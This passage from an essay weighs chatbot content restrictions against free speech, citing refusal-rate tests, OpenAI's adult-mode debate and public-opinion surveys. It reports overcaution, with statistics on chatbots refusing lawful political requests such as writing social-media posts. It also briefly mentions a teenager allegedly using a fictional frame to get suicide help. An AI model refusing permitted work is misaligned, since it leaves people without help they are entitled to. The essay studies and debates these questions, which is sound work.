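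Refusal training can extend restrictions to ordinary topics, as the experiments on refusal triggers showed, and so can vague rules. None of the seven companies with rules on hate speech explained what legitimate aim the rules served, and DeepSeek's rules banned anything "offensive" or "vulgar". *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how chatbot policies classify subjects like abortion where these are crimes. A rule against helping with crime could easily block someone looking for medical information.

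Governments can also press companies to use these restrictions for political purposes. Mchangama writes in his FIRE essay that Google limited Gemini's factual answers about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, for much of 2024 after the Indian government accused the company of breaking the law.

### How often chatbots refuse lawful requests

The Future of Free Speech has tested chatbots on controversial but lawful topics since early 2024. In that year's study, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt asked for the main arguments behind contested claims, such as that transgender women shouldn't compete in women's tournaments. They also asked for Facebook posts for and against the claims. The 2025 study used a larger set of 64 prompts per model, 24 for arguments and 40 for posts:

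| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | No figure given |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | No figure given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | No figure given |
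| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | No figure given |

Every model except the two Chinese ones accepted all the requests for arguments. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused such requests only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The American and French models refused only requests for Facebook posts. Refusing to write a post is less restrictive than refusing to give arguments, since a user who has the arguments can write the post, but it is still a loss for someone who needs help with writing.

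Claude accepted 47 prompts and GPT-5 accepted 51, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers sent each prompt only once and only in English. They used the developer API, though refusal rates were consistent when they checked 12 prompts per model in the ordinary chat interface. That suggests the refusals came from training, or from filters that run in both places.

The study shows that some chatbots refused ordinary political requests, but it doesn't show that fear of catastrophe caused the refusals. The think tank deliberately left illegal content and existential risks out of its prompts, and itself calls safeguards "natural and necessary". Anthropic's acceptance rate also doubled while the company was developing its weapons classifiers. The prompts changed between the two tests, so the exact increase is unreliable, but a company can evidently become more relaxed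 about politics while getting stricter about weapons.

The think tank concludes that companies can allow more lawful expression without compromising safety. That may well be true, but the study measured only whether the models answered, not whether their answers did any harm.

### Treating adults like adults

When critics including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected to erotica on ChatGPT, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He compared the planned age limit to the one for R-rated films. He has a point, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and they didn't choose OpenAI to decide which legal fiction they may read. An adult who asks for an erotic story also isn't obviously harming anybody.

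Much of the opposition concerns children. Altman agrees that teenagers' safety should come before their freedom, so his dispute with child-safety groups is partly about whether the age check works. Common Sense Media's tests are a problem for Altman because ChatGPT kept accounts in the adult version even after testers said they were 13.

The advisers' concern about emotional dependence is harder to answer because it would remain even if every user proved their age. According to The Decoder, one adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. The comparison with films is weak here because a film ends after two hours and doesn't adapt to the person watching it.

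Defenders of adult freedom can point out that we let adults drink and gamble despite the risk of addiction. This is a good argument if people understand the risk and can stop. But dependence makes stopping harder, so a company that values autonomy should care about preventing it. Spending limits and an easy way to leave might prevent dependence while still letting adults choose.

The advisers are well placed to judge the risk, since OpenAI lists members with backgrounds in psychology, digital mental health and paediatrics. Their expertise is less useful for deciding whether adults should be free to take that risk, which is a question of values. There is also little evidence about how large the risk is. The Next Web reports that OpenAI planned long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. That was sensible, but the research would have been more useful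 before OpenAI announced the feature.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. This is a reason to want evidence from people who don't profit from users' attachment, though it doesn't refute his argument about freedom. When OpenAI delayed the feature, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

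Altman's example of a story about suicide is a harder case than erotica. A novelist has a good reason to ask for one, but Adam Raine allegedly used a fictional character as a cover story, and a 16-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult could do the same. The model can reduce this conflict by writing the scene without usable details of the method, which keeps instructions from the teenager while taking very little from the novelist. This works for both adults and teenagers, so it doesn't depend on the age check.

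### What surveys can justify

Most surveys find support for restrictions, but the results depend heavily on the question. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important various criteria were when they chose AI services. Measures to stop the AI "from generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" averaged 5.65 in the US and 5.29 in Germany, while encouraging positive social values averaged 4.55 and 4.43.

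In the survey, stronger supporters of free speech rated safety measures slightly higher than other respondents did. The researchers suggest that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech. Mchangama would object that people have a right to receive information even if a machine wrote it. The survey also dates from March 2024, and its question combined illegal content with anything "harmful" and didn't mention wrongful refusals.

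The Future of Free Speech (2025) found similar results when it surveyed 33 countries in October 2024. The survey covered about 52,000 people, according to a FIRE podcast. Fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Reason reports that 53% of US respondents supported government regulation of AI-generated speech, and only 21.5% would tolerate deepfakes of politicians. These findings are more credible because they are unwelcome to the organisation that published them.

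More recent polls cover specific uses. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adults, 76% opposed AI providing "instructions for making weapons". But 54% also opposed it providing medical information, even "without providing definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans". A company that followed the majority on medical information would remove one of a chatbot's most useful functions.

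In a poll of over 2,000 registered voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 61% thought it unacceptable for companies to offer chatbots "designed to form romantic or erotic relationships with users", and 82% would bar under-16s from them. The first result is evidence against assuming that the public shares Altman's view. But a chatbot designed for relationships is different from one that will write an erotic story on request, and the poll doesn't settle what people think of the second kind.

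Support for protecting children is much stronger. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, found that about nine in ten Americans opposed letting companies offer minors sexualised chatbots. People also seem willing to accept some inconvenience. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 9,750 American adults about "requiring people to verify their age before using social media sites", and 78% were in favour, up from 71% in 2023. They might feel differently about chatbots, because many people tell chatbots things they would never post.

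FIRE's polls show that public support can depend on whether a question mentions a trade-off. In *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 92% of 1,000 Americans said it was at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. That is easy to agree with because the question mentions no trade-off. In *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 47% put free speech in politics first even if that allowed some deceptive content. The questions differ in other ways too, but support for safety measures might well fall similarly if pollsters mentioned the trade-offs.

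Public preference is a reasonable guide to a chatbot's default behaviour, because the company has to choose some default and most people will never change it. It can also show whether users would put up with an age check. But a survey can't show that a restriction prevents harm, and a majority that rarely needs a service can't decide how much losing it matters to the people who need it. Mchangama similarly writes that democracies "are not mere megaphones for majorities". A majority that wants fewer restrictions also can't consent to a weapons attack on behalf of its victims.

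A more useful survey would present both the benefit and the drawback of restriction. It could ask people whether they would accept a chatbot refusing one in every hundred of their own health questions if that prevented a given number of deaths, and then vary both numbers. It should also report separate results for doctors, biologists and people who use chatbots for emotional support, because they would receive most of the refusals.
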